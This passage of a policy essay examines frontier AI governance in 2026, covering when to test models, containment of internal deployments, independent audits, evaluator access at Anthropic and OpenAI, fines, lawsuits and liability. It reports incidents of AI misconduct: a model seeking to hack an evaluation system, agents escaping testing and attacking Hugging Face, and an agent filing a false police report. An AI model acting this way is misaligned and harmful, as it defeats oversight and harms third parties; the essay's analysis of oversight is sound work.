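Release is a convenient trigger for a testing duty because it is public and has a date. But testing tied to release comes too late for some of the most worrying behaviour, as it would have for the GitHub escape and the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn describes another case inside OpenAI, in which an unreleased model found that other models had submitted private solutions to the same problem and looked for a way to hack into the evaluation system to see them.

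AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is a change of emphasis for an institute that built its reputation on testing models before deployment. AISI wants to work with developers on technical practices and controls for these risks. It does not seek to make them mandatory, but hopes they will later inform formal standards. The Commons committee goes further and includes the lack of controls on internal deployment, training and containment among its ten gaps.

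Meta's proposal to share partly trained models with the government fits this diagnosis better than its opposition to review before release might suggest. Officials would get months of warning about a new ability, and Meta could release the final model without waiting for them.

But a partly trained model can differ greatly from the finished one. In the earlier worked example, two thirds of the computation came after the original training run. Officials who saw the model only at the end of that run would have missed the stage in which it learned from solving problems, as well as the safeguards, which developers mostly add late. Meta's plan also wouldn't let officials stop a model because of what they found, so their findings wouldn't inform any government decision unless Congress added one.

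Lawmakers could instead require the test at the start of internal deployment, as Thomas proposes. But developers produce many versions of a model during training and have to run each one to test it, so some use always comes before the first result. A sensible rule for that period would require developers to contain untested models by cutting them off from the internet, limiting the credentials they can reach and watching them while they run. Developers could then do a full evaluation before giving a model wide access to the company's code and computers, and again after any large increase in the model's ability.

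### Baselines without a test before release

A baseline that requires disclosure but not testing makes sense if its purpose is to gather evidence for later rules. However, it does not ensure that the evidence exists, because a developer can disclose everything it knows without having examined a particular danger.

For models that stay on the developer's servers, a baseline could also rely on containment, monitoring, prompt incident reports and a duty to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. This would have addressed the incidents of 2026 better than a test at release. But somebody may be harmed before anyone acts, and the approach depends on noticing that harm quickly. That risk is tolerable for a small break-in but not for a pathogen. It would therefore be reasonable to add compulsory testing for the few most serious dangers, using tests that outsiders can repeat. A bad result would lead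 to a fuller review and, if that confirmed the danger, a temporary block. Developers would not need a certificate of safety, which today's tests can't justify.

A coherent baseline for powerful open-weight models must include testing before release, because developers give up the control they need to monitor or withdraw a model when they publish its weights. Evaluators should test such a model with its safeguards removed, even though some useful models would then fail. Developers would have to keep those models on their own servers, where they could still correct a mistake about the danger.

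## Independent audits of AI companies

Containment and monitoring protect people only if a developer carries them out, and checking this requires an audit of the company because testing a model can't establish it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to information the company doesn't publish. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and so have some interest in the demand for audits.

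### Compliance, adequacy and acceptable risk

An auditor can ask whether a company followed its own safety framework, whether that framework is good enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a review every three months of the list of people who can reach its model weights, and the removal of anyone who no longer needs access. An auditor checks four reviews against personnel records and finds that the company removed everyone who had left on time. But the list has 900 names, because the framework sets no limit and managers approve almost every request. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of having their login stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%. With 50 names it would be about 5%. The auditor should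 call the framework inadequate even though the company followed it.

The risk of someone stealing the model's weights might still be acceptable. A thief with a stolen login can't get the weights if two people have to approve every copy, and the harm from a theft depends on what the model can do. An auditor can estimate the likelihood of theft and the harm it would cause, but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should bear. That decision belongs to legislators or a regulator.

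In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

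In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before the danger. A company can therefore misapply its framework while the risk is still low.

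In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to asking auditors whether the risk of losing control is acceptable, but a much weaker objection to asking them to check an access list.

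### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with an agreement on its scope, and a narrow scope can guarantee a clean result. An auditor allowed to examine only released models won't find out how the company runs its unreleased ones. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how executives make safety decisions. One reason, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

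The auditor also needs a standard. An auditor can use the company's own framework to check whether the company follows it, but needs something the company didn't write, such as a law or an agreed account of good practice, to judge whether the framework is adequate.

The access an auditor needs depends on the finding.

| Possible finding | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The company ran the tests it promised | Dated test records and the staff who ran them |
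| The tests understated what the model can do | The model without its safeguards, and enough computing power to repeat the tests |
| Models misbehave inside the company | Unreleased models, their raw reasoning and logs of past runs |
| Training rewarded deception | Training data, versions of the model saved during training, and records of changes to the training |
| Too many people can reach the weights | Access lists, system logs and permission to attempt a break-in |
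| Executives overrode safety staff | Board papers, internal messages and private interviews |

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence outsiders can place in the results. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. The paper treats AAL-1 as the best practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers aim for this level soon.

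AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet feasible, so any audit done today relies partly on trusting the company. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company. A low-level audit would check the access list the company supplied, whereas an AAL-4 audit would have to show that there was no hidden route to the model weights.

The company should be able to correct factual errors in the auditor's draft findings but not soften the conclusions. Findings also go out of date. If the developer with 900 names brought in 300 contractors a week after the audit, the auditor's estimate would be wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold.

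The company then asks for redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report while the public gets a redacted version or a summary. A company that can redact anything it calls confidential could also remove the embarrassing parts, so the auditor must at least be allowed to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether it mattered.

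Someone has to check that a company fixes the problems an audit finds. After METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October, OpenAI extended the monitoring, but no rule required it to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation needs a "clear allocation of responsibilities" to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise". She said third-party assessments had repeatedly shown their limits in industries from finance to aviation.

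### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Outside assessors have won better terms over the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything and made the contract's terms confidential. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

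In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source pointed out that what a company considers secret can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

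The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. This comparison overstates the team's independence, because a bank can't end its examiners' access.

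In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Two of the four assessors have described their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
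| Duration | Open-ended, as far as announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company veto | None | None announced | On results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
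| Can the assessor discuss redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions | Yes, if they affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better as written, but how they will work in practice is less certain. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could share their broadest conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is much broader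 than the right it announced in October, perhaps because the work began in August.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the whole document. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. An auditor with deeper access sees more that the company wants to protect, so redaction rules matter most in the audits that could reveal the most.

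OpenAI's terms have more serious gaps. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour, it could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report, but not to the public. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

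Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when employees outside a pre-approved group approach the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer whose managers had dismissed a safety warning would probably not repeat it to Apollo if OpenAI had to be involved first.

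Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for choosing credible assessors without being forced to, but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

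### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the client, and a client can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Standards can therefore fall even if neither says anything improper.

The best evidence of this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated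 a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully on plants that had not hired them. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group.

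Because the researchers changed several things together, the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the common pool. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. A second technician can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but competent evaluators may disagree about what a model's behaviour means. The plants also faced a regulator that could close them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the usual arrangement corrupts audits, but weaker evidence about how well the remedy would work for AI.

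Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Most nonprofit AI assessors avoid direct payment from the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations, although companies give it free access and computing credits, and Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot. But these assessors depend on an invitation from the company. If a company withdrew METR's access, no other developer could replace that access, so METR has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

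Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they assess. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has also partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

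Of the five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues compared, Anthropic gives the most detail on keeping assessors independent, and its proposals include assigning them at random. Random assignment is close to the Gujarat design, especially if assessors are paid from a common pool. But few organizations can do the work. According to Reuters, one idea in the talks was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. With six developers and five qualified auditors, that rule would leave one developer without an auditor and the rest with little chance of a different one each year. Random assignment would work better if auditors could serve several developers with separate teams, and if each draw included only auditors qualified in the subject.

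Google instead wants established audit firms to do annual audits, with three procedural protections for the companies audited. Large firms have the staff to start quickly, and one AI client would be a small part of their income. They also know how to check whether a company followed its own process, which is what Google wants them to do first. However, Andersen was also large and established, and size doesn't help a firm judge whether a biological threshold is too high.

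Brundage and colleagues propose adding safeguards that suit either plan. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for the easiest terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

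### Standards without a new agency

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies need an independent body to write standards and auditors to check compliance, but not a new regulator. He expects any new agency to answer to the White House, because the president can now dismiss the heads of almost all agencies. The companies already have frameworks, review committees and system cards, but they can't themselves supply an outsider to confirm that they followed their procedures, or a written standard for that outsider to apply.

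Gadinis's model is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in London in 1973 and controlled it for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standards board became independent of its industry funders. Members had to leave their firms and work for the board full-time, and a foundation outside their control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

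The design is attractive because it leaves politicians little to control. A president who disliked a standard on internal deployment could block a candidate for the board but couldn't rewrite the standard. The design would also fix the main weakness of the labs' planned Standards Authority, whose founders would write the rules for their own auditors.

But the accounting club reformed because a government agency refused to recognize it, and companies submit to audits largely because the law requires audited accounts. An AI standards board would need similar government backing, or the developers that most need an audit could decline one. An existing regulator or a state legislature could provide that backing by requiring a yearly audit against the board's standard. OpenAI already says that every state law should require independent audits, and its response to a board it didn't control would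 help show how independent it wants those audits to be.

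## Penalties, lawsuits and other enforcement

An audit changes a developer's behaviour only if somebody can act on a bad report. Every other duty in a baseline standard also needs enforcement. Somebody must be able to discover a breach and have the power to respond, and the response must leave the company worse off than if it had complied.

Safety incidents can be hard for regulators to discover. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. But an official who relied on public disclosures would have known about only a third of the incidents. The higher figure came out because the state's attorney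 general was investigating.

### The penalty clauses

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*) have similar penalty clauses. The EU AI Act's are in Articles 93 and 101.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
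| Conduct covered | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | The same four | Intentional or negligent breach of the rules for general-purpose models, including refusing officials access to a model |
| Who acts | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
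| Power to restrict a model | None | None | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a state Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster explain that New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million. New York also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, according to AI Law Wiki.

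SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a start-up that fails to publish a report with its model. The law also does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company ignores its framework for a year while releasing four models, a court could count one violation, four or many more.

There is no public sign that California has sought a penalty under SB 53, although the Midas Project's accusation about missing risk assessments gave the state an obvious case to pursue. New York can't enforce its law until January. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers only since August, and there is no public sign that it has fined any.

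### What a fine costs

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day. Its revenue would cover a $1 million fine in about ten minutes and New York's $3 million fine in about half an hour. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

A regulator also has to detect a breach before it can fine the company. If the chance of detection is 10% and the regulator always imposes the maximum, the expected fine falls to $100,000 in California, about a minute of the company's revenue, and to $150 million in Europe, a little over a day's revenue.

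If the company could skip a month of required testing, and releasing its model early raised that month's revenue by 2%, it would gain about $82 million. As in the two-lab example, a penalty would work only if its expected cost exceeded this gain. A single fine at California's maximum would fall far short even if detection were certain. The European maximum would be enough with a 10% chance of detection but not with a 5% chance, when its expected cost would be $75 million.

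FINRA's fines suggest that regulators seldom impose the maximum, so real deterrence is probably weaker than the maximum implies. But even a small fine comes with a public finding that the company broke the law, which may worry investors and help anyone suing over the same conduct. Unlike larger fines, better detection may also reveal a problem in time to fix it.

### Other ways to make a breach expensive

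Suspending a model can cost the company far more than a fine. If one model brought in half of the company's revenue, a week's suspension would cost it about $480 million. The suspension would also hurt hospitals and software firms that relied on the model, which could make officials reluctant to order it. Narrower orders would be easier to use, such as a ban on signing up new customers or on giving internal agents access to the internet.

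The federal government could make expulsion from a voluntary standards body costly by buying only from members. It can already debar a contractor, usually for up to three years, which shuts the company out of new contracts across the executive branch.

Another advantage of contracts is that the False Claims Act applies to them. If a developer falsely certified that its model had passed the tests a federal contract required, it could owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who knew the truth could sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. That gives the people most likely to notice a breach a strong reason to report it, but only where the government has paid for something.

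Lawmakers could also make a named executive answer for the company's claims. After the Enron scandal, Congress required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. New York's Department of Financial Services already requires the top executive and head of security at each firm it regulates to sign a yearly cybersecurity statement. Its new AI office could try to require something similar for safety frameworks. The chief executive should be one of those who sign, because if only a safety officer signed, the company could blame that person for someone else's decision. Thomas's plan to license safety officers would help them refuse to sign, but it wouldn't let them control the release date.

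### The cases of 2026

Because no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, plaintiffs have turned to older laws on unfair business practices, dangerous products and computer crime.

| Case | Main legal basis | What the plaintiffs or officials want | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California against OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, penalties, surrender of profits | The suit singles out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem | Filed 16 November |
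| Florida and other states against OpenAI | In Florida, consumer protection, negligence, strict liability and nuisance | In Florida, changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages | OpenAI says it has built in protections for children | Florida filed on 1 June; others followed |
| Class action against OpenAI | California's computer-crime law | Unclear from public reports | Unclear from public reports | Under way by late September |
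| Four nonprofits against five developers | Unfair Competition Law | A halt to frontier development | None filed by 13 November | Filed 12 November |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony | Anthropic warned of possible costs and design changes | No public charges |

#### California and the Hugging Face break-in

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of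 answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for. SB 53 penalizes such failures with fines of up to $1 million, but California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants under its Unfair Competition Law. One likely reason is that SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to change its conduct.

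The older law's fines could also be larger, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the total is $400,000, about four minutes' revenue for the company in the example. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face is a violation, the total is $88 million. California courts have accepted very high counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation.

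OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Those steps might persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary. The comparison with other labs is a weaker defence if the case depends on whether OpenAI was careful enough. In a 1932 case, two coal barges sank in a storm while being towed by tugs without working radios. The court held the tugs' owner responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged".

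The precedent set by the case would depend on which claim succeeds. A nuisance ruling would go furthest, since it would mean that developers owe the public a secure test environment even for models they never sell. California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before, holding paint companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint they knew to be dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to opioid marketing. If California wins only on deception, developers could avoid similar liability by keeping their promises or making fewer of them, and SB 53 has the same weakness. A settlement might fix OpenAI's practices without establishing any duty for the rest of the industry.

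#### Chatbots, consumers and computer crime

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and alleges that a 16-year-old died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It also wants CEO Sam Altman to pay personally, which would give executives at other companies a reason to pay attention to their safety teams' warnings.

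The negligence claim addresses the duty of care most directly. Florida has to show that OpenAI owed users reasonable care, failed to provide it and caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, but courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. A win on either claim would mostly protect people who use a released chatbot and would do less for an outsider such as Hugging Face, which was harmed by an internal model.

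The class action over the Hugging Face break-in comes closer to that problem. Duball notes that it relies on California's computer-crime statute and argues that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. A state law in force since January 2026 supports that argument, because it bars developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defense. However, the computer-crime statute punishes people who "knowingly" gain access without permission. The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening, since the company says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. A developer that monitored its agents badly might then be safer under the statute than one that monitored them closely, so the statute is a poor basis for a general duty.

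The federal inquiry began in the summer. In October, CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible consumer-protection violations and wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and against practices that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It usually can't fine a company for a first such offence. More often, the company agrees to a 20-year order and pays more than $50,000 for each later breach. Such an order could require one developer to do testing or monitoring, but it wouldn't bind the developer's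 rivals.

#### The suit to halt frontier development

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits have gone much further, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Two of the legal teams behind the class action also represent them. The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

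The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words, including executives' statements that their technology could cause a catastrophe. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat making an unsafe product as inevitable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs identify five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

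A victory would establish that continuing to develop frontier models despite a known catastrophic risk can itself be an unfair business practice. That would go far beyond existing law. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can do so by diverting staff time to fight the practice. Judges may also decline a case that would require them to regulate a complex industry, as supervising a freeze on AI research clearly would. The suit could also discourage executives from speaking about risks, because if their warnings become the main evidence against them, their lawyers will tell them to stop giving them.

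### Liability after harm or rules before it

The economist Steven Shavell argued in a 1984 paper that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because companies can then choose the precautions. Liability also costs less to run, since courts act only when somebody is hurt. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when it would probably not be sued. Frontier AI developers know far more about their risks than officials do, which favors liability, but the worst accidents could cost more than any developer is worth, which favors regulation.

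Suppose a developer worth $200 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected liability is only $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth four times its price.

Insurance could close part of this gap. Since 1957, Congress has made the owners of nuclear reactors carry private insurance in exchange for a limit on their liability. The government at first covered losses beyond that insurance, but in 1975 Congress began to replace the government's coverage with a shared pool that the owners pay into after a serious accident. Each site now needs $500 million of private insurance, and the pool brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give developers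 a reason to watch one another, and insurers could charge more to a company with poor controls, as they do to a nuclear plant with a bad INPO grade. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. A pool of six or seven developers would also be much smaller than one with dozens of reactors, and even $16 billion is under 1% of the loss in the example.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, Weil would have courts add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. If a break-in did $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the extra damages would be about $100 million. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe that might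 leave nobody to collect damages. However, the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and in this example they would be a hundred times. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which AI experts can't yet do reliably.

Proving who caused the harm is another obstacle. If a terrorist uses a model, two textbooks and a friend's advice, a victim's lawyer must show that the model made a difference. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes such cases easier to win. It lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

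Courts are also slow. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, and the Supreme Court settled the punitive damages in 2008. A frontier developer would have replaced its models dozens of times in those 19 years. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster once a suit is filed, but California filed its suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Still, the events of 2026 show why liability is worth keeping. The attack fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now regards that as a mistake. California could sue anyway because its Unfair Competition Law doesn't require legislators or regulators to have foreseen the particular danger, in this case that agents would set up a message board and coordinate an attack.

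Rules and liability also make each other more useful. A duty to keep test records for several years gives a victim evidence, and a lawsuit can expose a danger the rules don't cover. Liability alone may be enough to deal with a stolen database, but not a released pathogen, because compensation would come too late and cover too little.

### Whether compliance should protect a company

Developers that accept a baseline may ask in return for protection from lawsuits, usually called a safe harbour. American negligence law normally gives them only partial protection. Obeying a safety rule helps a company's defence but doesn't decide the case, and breaking one counts heavily against it. SB 53 follows this approach by stating that its duties don't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. OpenAI therefore can't defeat California's suit merely by pointing out that SB 53 didn't require it to report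 the attack.

The first argument for more protection is that it would make liability more predictable. A developer that has run every required test could still face juries in 50 states, and they may disagree about what else the developer should have done. A safe harbour would also give companies a reason to join a voluntary standards body and might make them more willing to disclose problems. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework a defence against some claims over data breaches. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar benefit for AI developers certified by private standards bodies.

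The argument against this legal protection is that companies would do no more than the standard required. A company that had met the standard would have little legal reason to fix a danger the standard overlooked. In the earlier example of 500 models, the two dangerous models that passed the test would be released with legal protection as well as an official pass, and the people they harmed would bear the loss. The objection is stronger if developers helped write the standard.

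American medical device law ties a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits to the rigor of the government's review. The Food and Drug Administration spends many hours reviewing the riskiest devices before approving them, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that this approval blocks most lawsuits over their design. Manufacturers get much less protection for devices that pass a quicker review based on similarity to older ones. By that standard, a frontier developer should get no immunity for publishing a framework or certifying its own compliance. Passing a demanding outside test might earn the developer a presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim could overturn by showing that its executives knew of a danger the test had missed.

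Australia is considering a stricter version of this bargain. EconoTimes reports that the review of the Medicare break-in recommended examining a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", but did not settle how it would work. Australia already has such an offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials, and a company can avoid conviction by proving that it had adequate procedures to stop them. If the same defence applied to AI, a developer could cite its compliance with a baseline as evidence, but would still have to convince a court that the baseline was adequate.
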